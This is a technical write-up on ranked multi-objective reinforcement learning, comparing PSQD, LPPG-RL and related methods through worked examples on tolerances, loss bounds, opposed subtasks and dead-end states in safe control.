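The restricted rule gives an answer for the three subtasks that reward moving left, right and up. Suppose the agent moves on an open plane in steps of length 1, as in the navigation experiments by Rietz and colleagues. Each move is a pair (x, y) with x² + y² = 1, and the rewards are r₁ = −x, r₂ = x and r₃ = y. The designer ranks the subtasks in this order, with ε₁ = 0.3 and ε₂ = 0.1.

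The best move for the first subtask is fully left, with x = −1. A tolerance of 0.3 allows every move with x from −1 to −0.7. Among these, the second subtask's best value comes from x = −0.7, the move that goes least far to the left. Its tolerance of 0.1 therefore leaves x from −0.8 to −0.7. The third subtask chooses the move in this range that rises most. Since y = √(1 − x²), that is x = −0.7, and the agent moves

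(−0.7, 0.714).

An agent with a soft policy would not always make this move. With an entropy weight of 1, it would move down and to the left about 21 per cent of the time, because such moves can also have x between −0.8 and −0.7.

With γ = 0.9, the Q-functions show why the set of actions in the maximum matters more than the retraining. The greedy Q₂ is x + 9, which is correct if the agent goes fully right after this move. The adapted Q₂ is x − 6.3, which is correct if the agent then keeps moving with x = −0.7, the highest x that the first subtask allows.

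| Q-function for subtask 2 | Maximum taken over | Best x | Value of that move | Range of x left for subtask 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | All moves | 1 | 10 | None |
| Adapted | All moves | 1 | −5.3 | None |
| Greedy | Moves that subtask 1 allows | −0.7 | 8.3 | −0.8 to −0.7 |
| Adapted | Moves that subtask 1 allows | −0.7 | −7 | −0.8 to −0.7 |

Adaptation lowers all the values by 15.3, so every shortfall stays the same. A Q-value for the combined agent's policy is still defined for any first action, and a first step to the right still earns more of r₂ than a step to the left. Learning under the arbiter's policy is therefore not enough to make opposed subtasks compatible.

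The restricted rule works by giving the lower-ranked subtask a larger effective tolerance. Under the second subtask's greedy Q-function, the best action has a value of 10, and the best action that the first subtask allows has a value of 8.3. Adding this difference of 1.7 to the second subtask's own tolerance of 0.1 gives an effective tolerance of 1.8. Subtasks with opposed horizontal rewards have a common action when their tolerances add up to at least 2. The original tolerances of 0.3 and 0.1 add up to only 0.4, but 0.3 and 1.8 add up to 2.1.

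A designer can log this gap of 1.7 as a sign of conflict. If the gap is at most ε₂, the first two subtasks share an action even without the relaxation. If it is larger, the second subtask has an action only because the rule relaxed its requirement. That may be fine for a preference, such as saving battery power, but not for a second safety limit, because the agent would keep acting and break that limit without raising an error.

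The opposed second subtask still affects the first. It forces x to be at least −0.8, so the first subtask loses at least 0.2 on every move, whatever the third subtask rewards. In this example, the upward reward alone would have led to the same move, because a move of fixed length rises more when it goes less far sideways. If the third subtask also rewarded moving left, however, the agent would go fully left without the second subtask but only to x = −0.8 with it.

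Over an endless run with γ = 0.9, the first subtask's return is 7, compared with a maximum of 10. The second subtask's return is −7, compared with −10 if the agent always went fully left, so its 3-point gain equals the first subtask's loss. If the designer ranks right first and left second, with the same tolerances at each rank, the agent moves (0.7, 0.714). The ranking determines which subtask has the lower return, but the agent cannot go left and right at once under any ranking.

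The loss of 3 is also ten times the first subtask's tolerance. Q₁ predicts a total of 9.7 for the chosen move because it is calculated as if the agent will go fully left from the next step on. PSQD corrects the last subtask's forecast in this way but never retrains Q₁ after adding lower-ranked subtasks, so some illusion of control remains in Q₁. If no move falls short by more than ε₁ according to an exact greedy Q₁, the total loss is at most ε₁ / (1 − γ), which is 3 here.

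Opposed rewards also leave little stored data for adaptation. If the second subtask's soft policy has an entropy weight of 1, only about 8 per cent of its moves have x ≤ −0.7. With a weight of 0.1, the share is less than one in ten million. The stored data may also include moves from early in training, when the policy was more random, but an agent that learned to go right has recorded very little about going left, so new trials may be necessary.

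### Navigation experiments

Rietz and colleagues tested PSQD on a point that moves around a 20-unit-wide square with an obstacle shaped like an upside-down U. The first subtask gives a penalty that grows as the agent gets close to the obstacle, plus a further penalty of 10 for being inside it. The second gives a reward of −5 for every step outside a goal area along the top of the square. The obstacle does not block the agent, so an agent that ignores the first subtask can drive straight through it.

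The zero-shot agent never collided with the obstacle, but from some starting points in the middle it went up into its hollow and stayed there. The agent had learned its goal values in separate training, where it could continue straight up, and the avoidance constraint blocked that route.

Adaptation lowered the goal values inside the hollow, and the agent learned to drive out and around. Rietz and colleagues ran the adaptation once with new trials and once with only the transitions stored from the goal subtask's training. Both versions had average returns close to those of the benchmark path planner, while the zero-shot agent did considerably worse.

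They also compared PSQD with five other methods:

- Soft actor-critic and proximal policy optimization are two standard learning algorithms. Rietz and colleagues added a penalty to each for moving away from the trained avoidance policy.
- A version of PSQD subtracted 100 from the goal reward for each forbidden action instead of ruling the action out.
- The other two were a soft version of Q-decomposition and the method of Haarnoja and colleagues for combining soft Q-functions.

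PSQD was the only method that avoided all collisions while it learned to reach the goal. Some of the others got more reward on the goal subtask because they took a shortcut through the obstacle. Even the penalty of 100 did not preserve the agent's learned avoidance performance, which supports ruling actions out instead of penalizing them.

Rietz and colleagues knew of no earlier method for general ranked problems with continuous actions, so they built the baselines for PSQD themselves from methods that were not designed for strict rankings. Simple changes to standard algorithms did not work on this task, but the results give little evidence of how PSQD compares with a method built for the same purpose.

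Another demonstration added the right side of the square as a second goal and always ranked avoidance first. When the top ranked second, the agent drove to the top and then to the side, and when the side ranked second, it did the reverse. From the same position near the bottom left, the second-ranked subtask allowed only upward moves in the first case and only rightward moves in the second.

### A nine-dimensional robot arm

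The other test environment was a simulated Franka Emika Panda robot arm. An action sets nine joint positions, and the state consists of 18 joint positions and velocities. The first subtask gives a reward of −10 whenever any joint is inside a forbidden block. The second rewards the arm for bringing its hand close to a target and gives a bonus of 100 for reaching it.

The zero-shot arm stayed out of the block, and adaptation improved its performance considerably. An arm controlled by the sum of the two separately trained Q-functions took a shorter path through the block and collected large penalties. Rietz and colleagues acknowledge that Haarnoja and colleagues, who proposed this method, never claimed it would respect a ranking. The result does show that the indicator and the sampling procedure can work when there are too many actions for an arbiter to list.

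None of these experiments tests exactly opposed rewards. Most do not test the guarantee of a non-empty set either, because two ranked subtasks have only one constraint. The demonstration with three subtasks has two constraints, but its goals are compatible. A direct test would rank left, right and up, adapt them in that order, and compare the results of taking the maximum over all actions and over only the allowed ones. The calculation above predicts an empty set when the maximum is over all actions and a move of (−0.7, 0.714) when it is over the allowed ones.

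### Later work

In *LPPG-RL*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) make two criticisms of PSQD. One is that it can fail when the subtasks' Q-values differ in scale. This is only partly right. Larger Q-values do not let one subtask outweigh the others, as they would in a sum, but each tolerance has to match the scale of its subtask's Q-values. If r₁ in the left-right-up example became ten times larger and ε₁ stayed at 0.3, the first subtask would allow only x ≤ −0.97, and the agent would move (−0.97, 0.243).

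The other criticism is that PSQD depends on a grid search over continuous actions, which takes a lot of computation. Rietz and colleagues describe random sampling instead, though that can also be computationally demanding.

Qiu and colleagues avoid the search by ranking the subtasks' gradients, the directions in which training changes the policy. They tested this method on their own navigation tasks and did not compare it with PSQD, so their results neither confirm nor contradict those of Rietz and colleagues.

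Training subtasks in order can also teach the lower-ranked ones to interfere less from the start. In *Value Iteration for Learning Concurrently Executable Robotic Control Tasks*, Tahmid and Notomista (2025) train tasks in order of importance and penalize interference with the more important ones. Each task has a function that estimates its remaining cost, and the robot makes progress by choosing an input that lowers it. If the inputs have no limits, a single input can lower all these functions at once when they respond to the robot's inputs in linearly independent directions, meaning no direction is a combination of the others. Tahmid and Notomista prove that their penalty can produce such independent tasks.

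The method is intended for redundant robots, which have more ways to move than any one task needs. A robot that can only move left or right has a single input direction, so no training can make two unfinished tasks independent. If the robot can also move up, a lower-priority task may learn to use that direction instead. Unlike PSQD, Tahmid and Notomista's method assumes that the designer knows how the robot responds to its inputs and that this response is deterministic. In return, the robot can change its priorities while running, whereas PSQD would have to adapt the affected subtasks again.

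*Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (Rietz, Kartašev and colleagues, 2026) shares two authors with PSQD and applies ordered training to behaviour trees, which switch between controllers as conditions change. It trains the controllers one after another and forbids actions that would undo steps the robot has already completed.

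## Choosing tolerances, or training without them

A tolerance limits the loss from a single decision, in units of the Q-function, but a designer usually cares about the loss over a whole run. The total can be 10 or 100 times larger than the tolerance, and in some problems no tolerance gives a useful joint action set. A designer can set the tolerance from a limit on the total loss, or use a training method that ranks the subtasks without comparing Q-values.

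### How small losses add up

Suppose the agent never takes an action that falls short of the subtask's best by more than ε, according to an exact greedy Q-function. Let L(s) be the total the agent loses from state s onwards, compared with the best possible return. If it takes action a in state s, Bellman's equation gives

L(s) = loss(s, a) + γE[L(s′)].

The first term is the loss from this decision and the second is the loss from all later ones. If L_max is the largest total loss in any state, then L_max ≤ ε + γL_max, and therefore

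L_max ≤ ε / (1 − γ).

The bound is the sum ε + γε + γ²ε + …, the loss of an agent that uses its full tolerance at every step. It is ten times the tolerance when γ is 0.9 and a hundred times when γ is 0.99. Errors in the Q-values accumulate in the same way. If each value may be wrong by r, an action that passes the test may have a true loss of ε + 2r. With γ = 0.99 and r = 0.05, the errors can add 10 to the total loss.

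Rietz and colleagues use the same symbol, ε_i, for the limit on a policy's total loss and for the threshold in the single-state test. A designer who uses the same number for both may get a much larger total loss than intended.

Discounting also makes a fixed tolerance strict near a goal and lax far from it. The goal subtask in their navigation experiments gives −5 for every step outside the goal area. With γ = 0.9, an agent N steps away that stands still for one step receives one more penalty at the end of its trip, which lowers its discounted return by 5 × 0.9^N. This is 4.5 at one step from the goal, 0.55 at 21 steps and 0.49 at 22 steps. With a tolerance of 0.5, the agent has to keep moving if it is within 21 steps of the goal, but at 22 steps it may stand still at every time step. If it never moves, its return falls by 4.9 in total, just inside the bound of 5, and it never reaches the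 goal.

In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues prove the same bound for agents that learn their Q-functions under a ranking. With a tolerance of τ at every rank, the loss on each of the top two subtasks is at most τ/(1 − γ) in the limit. The result does not extend to a third subtask. Suppose an agent makes one decision between two actions:

| Action | Subtask 1 | Subtask 2 | Subtask 3 |
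|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0.9 | 5 | 0 |

A larger tolerance for a subtask at the top of the ranking can lower the result for one at the bottom. With a tolerance of 0.05, only A is good enough for the first subtask, and the third subtask gets 10. With a tolerance of 0.2, both actions are good enough for the first subtask, but the second then allows only B, and the third gets 0.

Their proof that the agent reaches the exact ranked optimum requires a tolerance smaller than the gap between any two actions' values, for every subtask and state. They call this condition "quite strong" because the designer generally cannot work out the gap in advance. If two actions tie, no tolerance meets the condition as literally stated.

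### Two goals and a waiting action

The attractor example, in which an agent can take one of two goals or wait, is a hard case for tolerances. With rewards of 1 and γ = 0.9, waiting loses 0.1 under each subtask's greedy Q-function, and taking the other goal loses 1. Both subtasks could constrain the choice while a third, such as saving energy, picks from the joint action set.

| Tolerance of both subtasks | Subtask 1 accepts | Subtask 2 accepts | Joint action set |
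|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Empty |
| From 0.1 to just under 1 | Goal 1, waiting | Goal 2, waiting | Waiting |
| 1 or more | Everything | Everything | Everything |

Setting the tolerances equal never gives a useful action set. In the middle range, the feasibility test passes in every state and the agent waits forever. It loses 0.1 per step, which adds up to 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, the entire reward. At tolerances of 1 or more, the constraints exclude nothing, so the third subtask's policy may still be to wait.

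In general, waiting becomes acceptable at a tolerance of 1 − γ, so an agent that discounts future rewards less can get stuck waiting at a smaller tolerance. With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.01 is enough.

Unequal tolerances can leave only one action within both subtasks' tolerances. If subtask 1's tolerance is below 0.1 and subtask 2's is at least 1, that action is taking goal 1. But every action is then within subtask 2's tolerance, so the designer has in effect ranked subtask 1 first.

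An explicit ranking with a restricted maximum handles small tolerances better. With a tolerance of 0.05 for each subtask, subtask 1 allows only goal 1, subtask 2 cannot rule it out, and the agent takes it. With 0.1, subtask 1 also allows waiting, and the result depends on whether Q₂ is adapted. The greedy Q₂ is still 0.9 for waiting, so waiting is the only action left. The adapted Q₂ is zero for both remaining actions because goal 2 is no longer available, so the choice depends on the third subtask. If that subtask rewards saving energy, the agent waits and earns nothing on subtask 1. A safe tolerance for subtask 1 is therefore below 0.1 even under a ranking.

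### Starting from a total budget

A designer who can name an acceptable total loss δ can work backwards from the bound:

ε = (1 − γ)δ.

*Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) proved that this tolerance keeps the total loss within δ. Their planner applies it one rank at a time, and the ranking can change with the state. For example, when its driver is tired, a semi-autonomous car can put roads suitable for self-driving first, with no slack, and when the driver is alert, it can put travel time first, with some slack.

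In the two-goal problem, any budget below 1 gives a tolerance below 0.1, which rules out waiting. This is the right result for a ranked agent, which then takes goal 1. For unranked subtasks, the joint action set is empty.

The conversion is cautious because it assumes that the agent will use its full tolerance at every step. Suppose the budget is 1, γ is 0.9, and only one of the agent's decisions matters. One option lowers subtask 1's value by 0.5 and raises subtask 2's by 1,000. The total loss is within the budget, but it exceeds the per-step tolerance of 0.1, so the agent has to reject the option, however large the gain to subtask 2. This is a simple case of a 2015 result by Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein that per-state restrictions can make a policy arbitrarily worse than the best one.

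Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, cite that result and apply the budget to the whole run instead. Their agents minimise several ranked costs on the way to a goal. The planner minimises the first cost, then minimises the second while keeping the first within δ₁ of its minimum, and so on. The solution at each rank meets all the constraints of the next, so the problem never becomes infeasible. This guarantee requires that some policy is certain to reach the goal, and that the first cost is infinite for any policy that may never reach it.

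The best policy within a total budget may have to choose at random. In the paper's example, one path has a cost of 1 on the second objective and 0 on the first, and the other path has the reverse. With δ₁ = 0.3, the agent can take the second path 30 per cent of the time, which lowers its expected second cost from 1 to 0.7. A deterministic policy has to take the first path every time, so its second cost stays at 1.

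Random choice also helps with the two goals. An agent that flips a coin between them loses an expected 0.5 on each subtask, so each stays within a total budget of 0.5. No per-state test finds this solution. A tolerance of (1 − γ) × 0.5 = 0.05 leaves the joint action set empty, and a tolerance of 0.5 allows only waiting. However, the budget limits only the average loss from the starting state, and one of the subtasks still loses everything on any single run.

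Miura and colleagues compared their planner with the per-state rule on three kinds of problem. In a search-and-rescue task, the per-state rule's costs jumped as the tolerance rose, while the total budget gave a smoother trade-off. On one simulated racetrack, the per-state rule never worsened the first objective, yet the other costs were not significantly different, so the loss can be small in practice even though it has no theoretical limit.

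A total budget takes more computation and requires the environment's transition probabilities, which a learning agent usually lacks. On a racetrack with 74,636 states, a plain linear program took 362 to 884 seconds, depending on the budgets. A heuristic search that examined only promising states took 19 to 30 seconds.

### Why a tolerance brings back reward scale

A strict ranking doesn't depend on the size of the rewards. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner that describes exactly which changes leave a ranked comparison intact. The designer can multiply each subtask's values by any positive number, add a constant, and add any multiple of a higher-ranked subtask's values to those of a lower-ranked one. These changes don't affect the comparison because a lower subtask only breaks exact ties.

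With a tolerance, the lower subtask chooses among actions that are not exactly tied, so only adding a constant to its values remains harmless. For the robot in front of an obstacle, the avoidance values are 0 for backing off, −0.1 for going around and −10 for going through, and the goal values are 1, 6 and 8. Adding 100 times the avoidance values to the goal values changes them to 1, −4 and −992. Under a strict ranking, the robot backs off either way, but with a tolerance of 0.2, the change makes it back off instead of going around.

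The sensitivity to scale that Qiu and colleagues criticise in PSQD therefore comes from its tolerances, not from its ranking. A designer could try to remove this sensitivity by setting each tolerance to a fixed share of the range of Q-values in the current state. With a share of 5 per cent, the avoidance tolerance next to the obstacle would be 0.5, enough for the robot to go around it. In open space, where all directions are almost equally safe and the range might be only 0.02, the tolerance would fall to 0.001. The avoidance subtask would then forbid actions because of meaningless differences in Q-value, in the states where it should leave the most freedom.

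A budget in meaningful units avoids this, but it can require very accurate Q-values. Suppose each step inside an obstacle carries a penalty of 10, and the designer accepts a total loss of 1, a tenth of the penalty for one step. With γ = 0.99, the tolerance is 0.01, while the value of staying inside forever is −1,000. The Q-function would have to be accurate to about one part in 100,000 of its range, which is hard for a neural network to achieve.

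### Menus with a guaranteed total loss

Operations researchers have studied a related problem, in which a computer recommends several actions and a person picks one. A *set-valued policy* gives every state a menu of at least one action. Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, look for menus that keep the total loss within a limit Δ whichever listed actions the person takes. To check a menu, they compute the value W of the worst possible choices from it:

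W(s) = min over a in the menu of [r(s, a) + γE[W(s′)]]

This is Bellman's equation with a minimum in place of the maximum. The menu passes if V*(s) − W(s) is at most Δ in every state. Choosing from the menu at random, or differently on each visit, cannot bring the expected return below W.

Song and Marrero require the limit to hold for every model in a set of plausible models, with loss measured against each model's own optimum. They do not discuss subtasks, but their definitions cover subtasks if all the models share the same transitions and each uses one subtask's reward function. A menu then guarantees that every choice loses at most Δ on every subtask. To give subtasks different budgets, the designer can divide each subtask's rewards by its budget and set Δ to 1.

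A menu that meets the limit exists if and only if some policy with a single action per state meets it. Removing actions from a menu never increases the worst loss, so any valid menu can be cut down to one action per state. With a single subtask and a known model, a valid menu always exists because the optimal policy loses nothing, but with several subtasks there may be none.

In the two-goal problem, every single-action policy loses 1 on at least one subtask, so no menu meets a limit below 1. At a limit of 1, the menu can include every action. The middle range from the tolerance table, where waiting is the only common action, disappears because the check counts the total loss from waiting forever. The coin flip does not make a lower limit possible either, because a person choosing from a menu with both goals might always take the same one.

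To build menus, Song and Marrero first apply a local rule. An action qualifies if taking it now, and then earning Δ less than the optimum from the next state on, still leaves the agent within Δ of the optimum now. For a known model with the same limit in every state, this means

Q*(s, a) − γΔ ≥ V*(s) − Δ,

which rearranges to a loss of at most (1 − γ)Δ, the tolerance that Wray and colleagues derived. Song and Marrero then try to add the remaining actions one at a time, and keep each addition if the complete menu still passes. This second stage can recover actions like the one that costs 0.5 once and gains 1,000.

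Their simulation of sepsis treatment shows roughly how much the local rule leaves out. It has 144 states with eight actions each, or 1,152 entries. With γ = 0.99, a known model and a loss limit of 96.88 on the simulator's scale, the local rule kept 1,020 entries, and adding actions one at a time recovered the rest. When the model was uncertain, the local rule kept 712 entries and the full procedure kept 950.

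They also applied the method to ten years of blood-pressure treatment, with uncertain forecasts of each patient's blood pressure and cholesterol. With a limit of 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years, the method found more than one acceptable treatment for 93.6 per cent of the roughly 32 million American adults whose models allowed a choice. Treatment menus built as if the forecasts were exact met the limit for only 0.2 per cent. Each application has only one reward function, so neither tests the method on opposed subtasks.

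The method works only with finite sets of states and actions, which rules out a robot arm with continuous motor commands. Finding the largest valid menus is NP-hard even for a single known model, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. The step-by-step procedure returns a valid menu, but it may not be the largest.

### Ranking through policy updates

A designer can also rank subtasks while training a single policy, without forming a set of actions in each state. The policy is a neural network with parameters θ, and J_i(θ) is its expected total reward on subtask i. The gradient g_i is the direction in which a small change to θ raises J_i fastest. To keep lower-ranked subtasks from undoing what the policy has learned for the first, the training procedure can make only changes that do not lower J₁.

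Skalse and colleagues do this with Lagrange multipliers, which are adjustable penalty weights. They train the first subtask, record its performance k₁, and then maximise J₂ subject to J₁ ≥ k₁ − τ. If J₁ falls below the limit, the multiplier λ rises until the update favours the first subtask again. In practice, they train all the subtasks at once, with learning rates that make the higher-ranked ones settle first. The update is then a weighted sum of all the gradients, whose weights change during training.

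This problem stays feasible even when subtasks are opposed, because each limit is relative to a performance that the policy has already reached. If J₂ = −J₁, training the second subtask lowers J₁ until it reaches k₁ − τ. The combined gradient is (λ − 1)g₁, so the policy stops changing when λ reaches 1. The second subtask therefore improves by only τ. Skalse and colleagues shrink τ towards zero during training, which removes even this gain.

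In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu instead propose projecting gradients, a method they call Lexicographic Projection Optimization. According to Qiu and colleagues, this method and the one by Skalse and colleagues both still need thresholds that match the scale of the rewards, so the designer has to tune the thresholds by trial and error.

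### Projected gradients without tolerances

LPPG-RL, the method of Qiu and colleagues, sets the tolerances to zero by default. An update d to the parameters changes J_i by about g_i · d times the step size, so d is acceptable if

g_i · d ≥ 0 for every subtask i.

LPPG-RL takes the acceptable update closest to the gradient of the lowest-ranked subtask. The acceptable set is never empty, because d = 0 leaves the policy unchanged and so can't make any subtask worse, but training stalls when subtasks conflict.

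Suppose the policy has two parameters and three subtasks with the gradients

g₁ = (−1, 0), g₂ = (1, 0), g₃ = (0.6, 0.8).

The first two gradients are exact opposites. The first rules out any increase in the first parameter and the second rules out any decrease, so that parameter has to stay fixed. The acceptable update closest to g₃ is (0, 0.8). The third subtask keeps most of its gradient, and the other two are unaffected, at least for a small step.

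With only the first two subtasks, the acceptable update closest to g₂ is (0, 0), so the policy does not change. To handle this, Qiu and colleagues choose a number N at random before each update and consider only the top N subtasks. They write that if the resulting update is zero, the method drops the lowest subtask and tries again. In the example, it falls back to the first subtask alone and takes the update g₁ = (−1, 0).

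The pseudocode instead drops a subtask only if no update other than zero is acceptable. Here the policy could still change its second parameter without affecting either subtask, so the pseudocode does not drop one and returns an update of zero. With all three subtasks and N equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, the average update is (−0.67, 0.27) according to the description and (−0.33, 0.27) according to the pseudocode. Anyone implementing the method has to choose between them, since the first subtask trains twice as fast under the description.

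A pair of exactly opposed subtasks restricts a large network very little. It rules out change along one direction, so a third subtask in a network with 10,000 parameters can still use the other 9,999 dimensions. This is an advantage over a joint action set, where the same pair can leave a third subtask with no actions to choose from.

Gradients also show conflicts that greedy Q-functions don't show. In the corridor that ends in two doors, both greedy Q-functions favour going forward, but LPPG-RL evaluates both subtasks under the one policy the agent follows. If this policy usually goes left, going forward is good for the first subtask and equally bad for the second, so their gradients are opposed throughout the corridor.

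A designer can log how often the update is zero and which subtasks the method drops. But a zero update does not prove that subtasks conflict, because a subtask that has finished learning also has a gradient of zero. The gradient also averages over all the states the agent visited, so the designer cannot tell from it in which state two subtasks disagree.

The condition on d protects each subtask's current performance, not its best possible performance, so LPPG-RL gives no limit on the final loss like ε/(1 − γ). The protection is also approximate, because a step of any real size follows a straight line while J_i curves. Qiu and colleagues prove that an update worsens no subtask if the step size is at most the smallest value of

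2(g_i · d) / (M_i‖d‖²),

where M_i limits how sharply J_i can curve. In the example with three subtasks, g₁ · d is zero, so the largest step the proof covers is also zero. The same happens whenever the projection has to cancel part of a gradient, so the guarantee gives no usable step size in exactly the cases where subtasks conflict.

### Results for LPPG-RL

Finding the projected update takes little time when there are few subtasks. Qiu and colleagues use Dykstra's algorithm, which projects the gradient onto each subtask's acceptable region in turn and carries the corrections over to the next round. With three subtasks, Dykstra's algorithm took 0.93 milliseconds per update, while the fastest of three general-purpose solvers took 18.3. With ten subtasks, the times were 5.3 and 41.5 milliseconds. With 50, they were nearly equal, at 686 and 702 milliseconds, and with 100 the general-purpose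 solver was slightly faster.

In the main experiments, a point moves around a square with a rectangular obstacle in the middle. The subtasks, in order of priority, are to stay inside the square, avoid the obstacle, and reach one or two goals. Qiu and colleagues compared LPPG-RL with the methods of Skalse and colleagues and of Tercan and Prabhu, but not with PSQD. They also ran LPPG-RL without the random choice of N. The table gives average returns over ten runs of a million steps each. An obstacle return of 0 means the agent stayed out of the obstacle.

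| Method | One goal: obstacle | One goal: goal | Two goals: obstacle | Two goals: first goal | Two goals: second goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tercan and Prabhu | −19 | 714 | 0 | 631 | 246 |
| Skalse and colleagues | −20 | 740 | −10 | 753 | 382 |
| LPPG-RL without random N | −12 | 704 | 0 | 199 | 604 |
| LPPG-RL | 0 | 427 | 0 | 587 | 459 |

Only the full version of LPPG-RL completed every subtask. The other methods got higher goal returns in the one-goal task by going through the obstacle. Qiu and colleagues blame the two older methods' failures on thresholds and multipliers that are hard to set, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

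The version without random N got the two goals in the wrong order, even though it projected every gradient. It spent its early training near the lowest-ranked goal, so it saw little of the area relevant to the higher-ranked subtasks and estimated their gradients poorly. To enforce the ranking, the method had to give the higher-ranked subtasks enough training of their own as well as project the gradients.

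On the top-ranked subtask, staying inside the square, LPPG-RL scored 98 in the one-goal task while the other three methods scored 100, so under a strict ranking any of them would place above LPPG-RL. Qiu and colleagues attribute the difference to leftover random exploration, which is plausible given a spread of 2 points between runs.

A similar pattern appeared with a simulated humanoid robot, which had to stay upright first, move forward second and save energy third. LPPG-RL scored much higher on moving forward than a standard algorithm trained on a weighted sum of the three rewards (108 against 62), and it used less energy (16 against 27). It scored slightly lower on staying upright (543 against 571), but that difference is within the spread of the five runs. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that ranking the subtasks helped the top-ranked one.

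None of these tasks has opposed rewards. In the navigation task, a goal keeps giving reward after the agent's first visit, even if the agent leaves, so the agent can collect reward from both goals by visiting them in turn. The goals conflict only over which one the agent should visit first.

LPPG-RL also trains one policy for all subtasks from the start, with a fixed priority order. A designer therefore can't reuse the subtask policies in other combinations, which is the main reason for training them separately.

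## Keeping a common action available in later states

An arbiter that tests only the current state may choose an action that every subtask allows but that leads to a state where no such action exists. By the time the test fails, it may be too late to avoid breaking a constraint. To prevent this, a designer has to work out which states lead to these dead ends and keep the agent away from them.

### A car with a wall ahead and another car behind

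Suppose a self-driving car is moving at 4 m/s towards a wall and can brake at up to 1 m/s². Another car is following closely and will hit the self-driving car if it brakes at more than 0.5 m/s². A car moving at speed v that brakes at a constant rate b stops after v²/(2b) metres, so the self-driving car must brake at 8/d m/s² or more to stop within d metres.

| Distance to the wall | Steady braking that stops in time | Braking the following car allows | Common range |
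|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.4 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| 16 m | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 only |
| 12 m | 0.67 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | None |

At 12 metres, the car can still avoid the wall by braking hard, or avoid the following car by braking gently, but it can't do both. If it brakes at 0.5, it hits the wall at 2 m/s.

A car that starts braking steadily at 20 metres, at a rate in the common range, avoids this position. The danger arises when wall avoidance is trained separately, because its greedy Q-function assumes the car will be free to brake at 1 m/s² later, which would stop it within 8 metres. With one decision per second, coasting for another second at 20, 16 or 12 metres therefore carries no penalty in the wall subtask, and it is also safe with respect to the following car. A single-state test passes at all three distances and first fails at 8 metres, two seconds after the last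 chance to satisfy both constraints.

This is another case of the illusion of control, and adapting the subtasks in order corrects it. If the designer ranks the following car first and retrains wall avoidance with braking limited to 0.5, the new Q-function gives coasting at 16 metres a low value. Ranking the wall first also works here, because the retrained Q-function for the following car then reflects the hard braking that coasting makes necessary later.

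### Safe regions that do not combine

Control engineers call a set of states a *viability domain* if an agent that starts anywhere in it can stay in it forever. The intersection of two viability domains is not always a viability domain. *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (Breeden and Panagou, 2022) shows this with a robot heading into a corner between two walls.

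In one version of their example, the walls meet at a right angle and the robot moves at 1 m/s along the line halfway between them. Its acceleration can independently reach 1 m/s² along this line and 1 m/s² sideways. At 25 centimetres from the corner, it can still miss the left wall by braking and swerving right at full power, or miss the right wall by braking and swerving left. It cannot avoid both walls, because it cannot swerve both ways at once and braking in a straight line takes 50 centimetres.

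Researchers in reachability analysis study such problems by working backwards from a goal or a hazard. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2016) defines the states from which a hazard is unavoidable as those that lead to it under every possible control. The computation required to find this set grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so engineers often split the problem into parts and combine the results.

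The combined result can be wrong in some states, which He, Mariappan and colleagues (2025), in *Threshold Strategy for Leaking Corner-Free Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability with Decomposed Computations*, call *leaking corners*. These are the states where the value put together from the parts differs from the value computed for the whole system. They can occur in two cases:

- **Avoiding two hazards.** The engineer computes the states from which each hazard is unavoidable and joins the two sets. This leaves out states from which the agent has to hit one hazard but can choose which one, such as the car's state at 12 metres.
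- **Reaching two targets at once.** A robot with a top speed of 1 m/s can move one metre right in a second, or one metre up. It cannot do both in a second, because the diagonal is 1.41 metres long.

Both errors arise because the parts share one limited control. He et al. prove that, in the systems they study, the best control for one part uses all the available control, leaving none for the other part's own controls. They add that the problem also occurs when every part uses the full state. Training each subtask on complete observations therefore does not prevent it.

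Some combinations are exact, such as the union of two goals' sets of starting states when the agent only needs to reach one of the goals. In the other cases, an engineer can check for leaking corners before relying on the result. Jiang, Arfvidsson and colleagues (2024) do this for complex tasks made up of many reachable sets, and He and colleagues correct the values locally instead of recomputing everything.

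Breeden and Panagou prevent conflicts between constraints by designing each one for a machine with weaker controls than the real one, so the real machine has enough power to make all the corrections together. Their proof requires that no two constraints push the controls in directions more than 90 degrees apart, which holds for a corner of 90 degrees or wider. For a sharper corner, they add a third constraint that makes the machine slow down earlier.

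This proof doesn't cover exactly opposed constraints, because they push in directions 180 degrees apart. The idea can still work in particular cases. If the designer assumes the car can brake at only 0.5 m/s² instead of 1 m/s², the wall constraint becomes v² ≤ d instead of v² ≤ 2d, and a car moving at 4 m/s has to start braking at least 16 metres from the wall.

### Removing dead ends

If the agent has a finite number of states and actions, a computer can find all the dead ends by working backwards:

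1. In each state, list the actions that every constraint accepts.
2. Mark every state whose list is empty.
3. Remove any action that could lead to a marked state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no new state has an empty list.

Suppose the car can coast or brake at 0.5 or 1, and chooses once a second. The wall constraint accepts any action after which full braking would still stop the car in time. The following car rules out braking at 1. Among the states the car can reach from 20 metres are these:

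| Round | State marked | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 m from the wall at 4 m/s | Only braking at 1 would avoid the wall |
| 1 | 5 m at 3 m/s | Only braking at 1 would avoid the wall |
| 2 | 8.25 m at 3.5 m/s | Its only common action, braking at 0.5, leads to 5 m at 3 m/s |
| 3 | 12 m at 4 m/s | Coasting leads to 8 m at 4 m/s, and braking at 0.5 leads to 8.25 m at 3.5 m/s |

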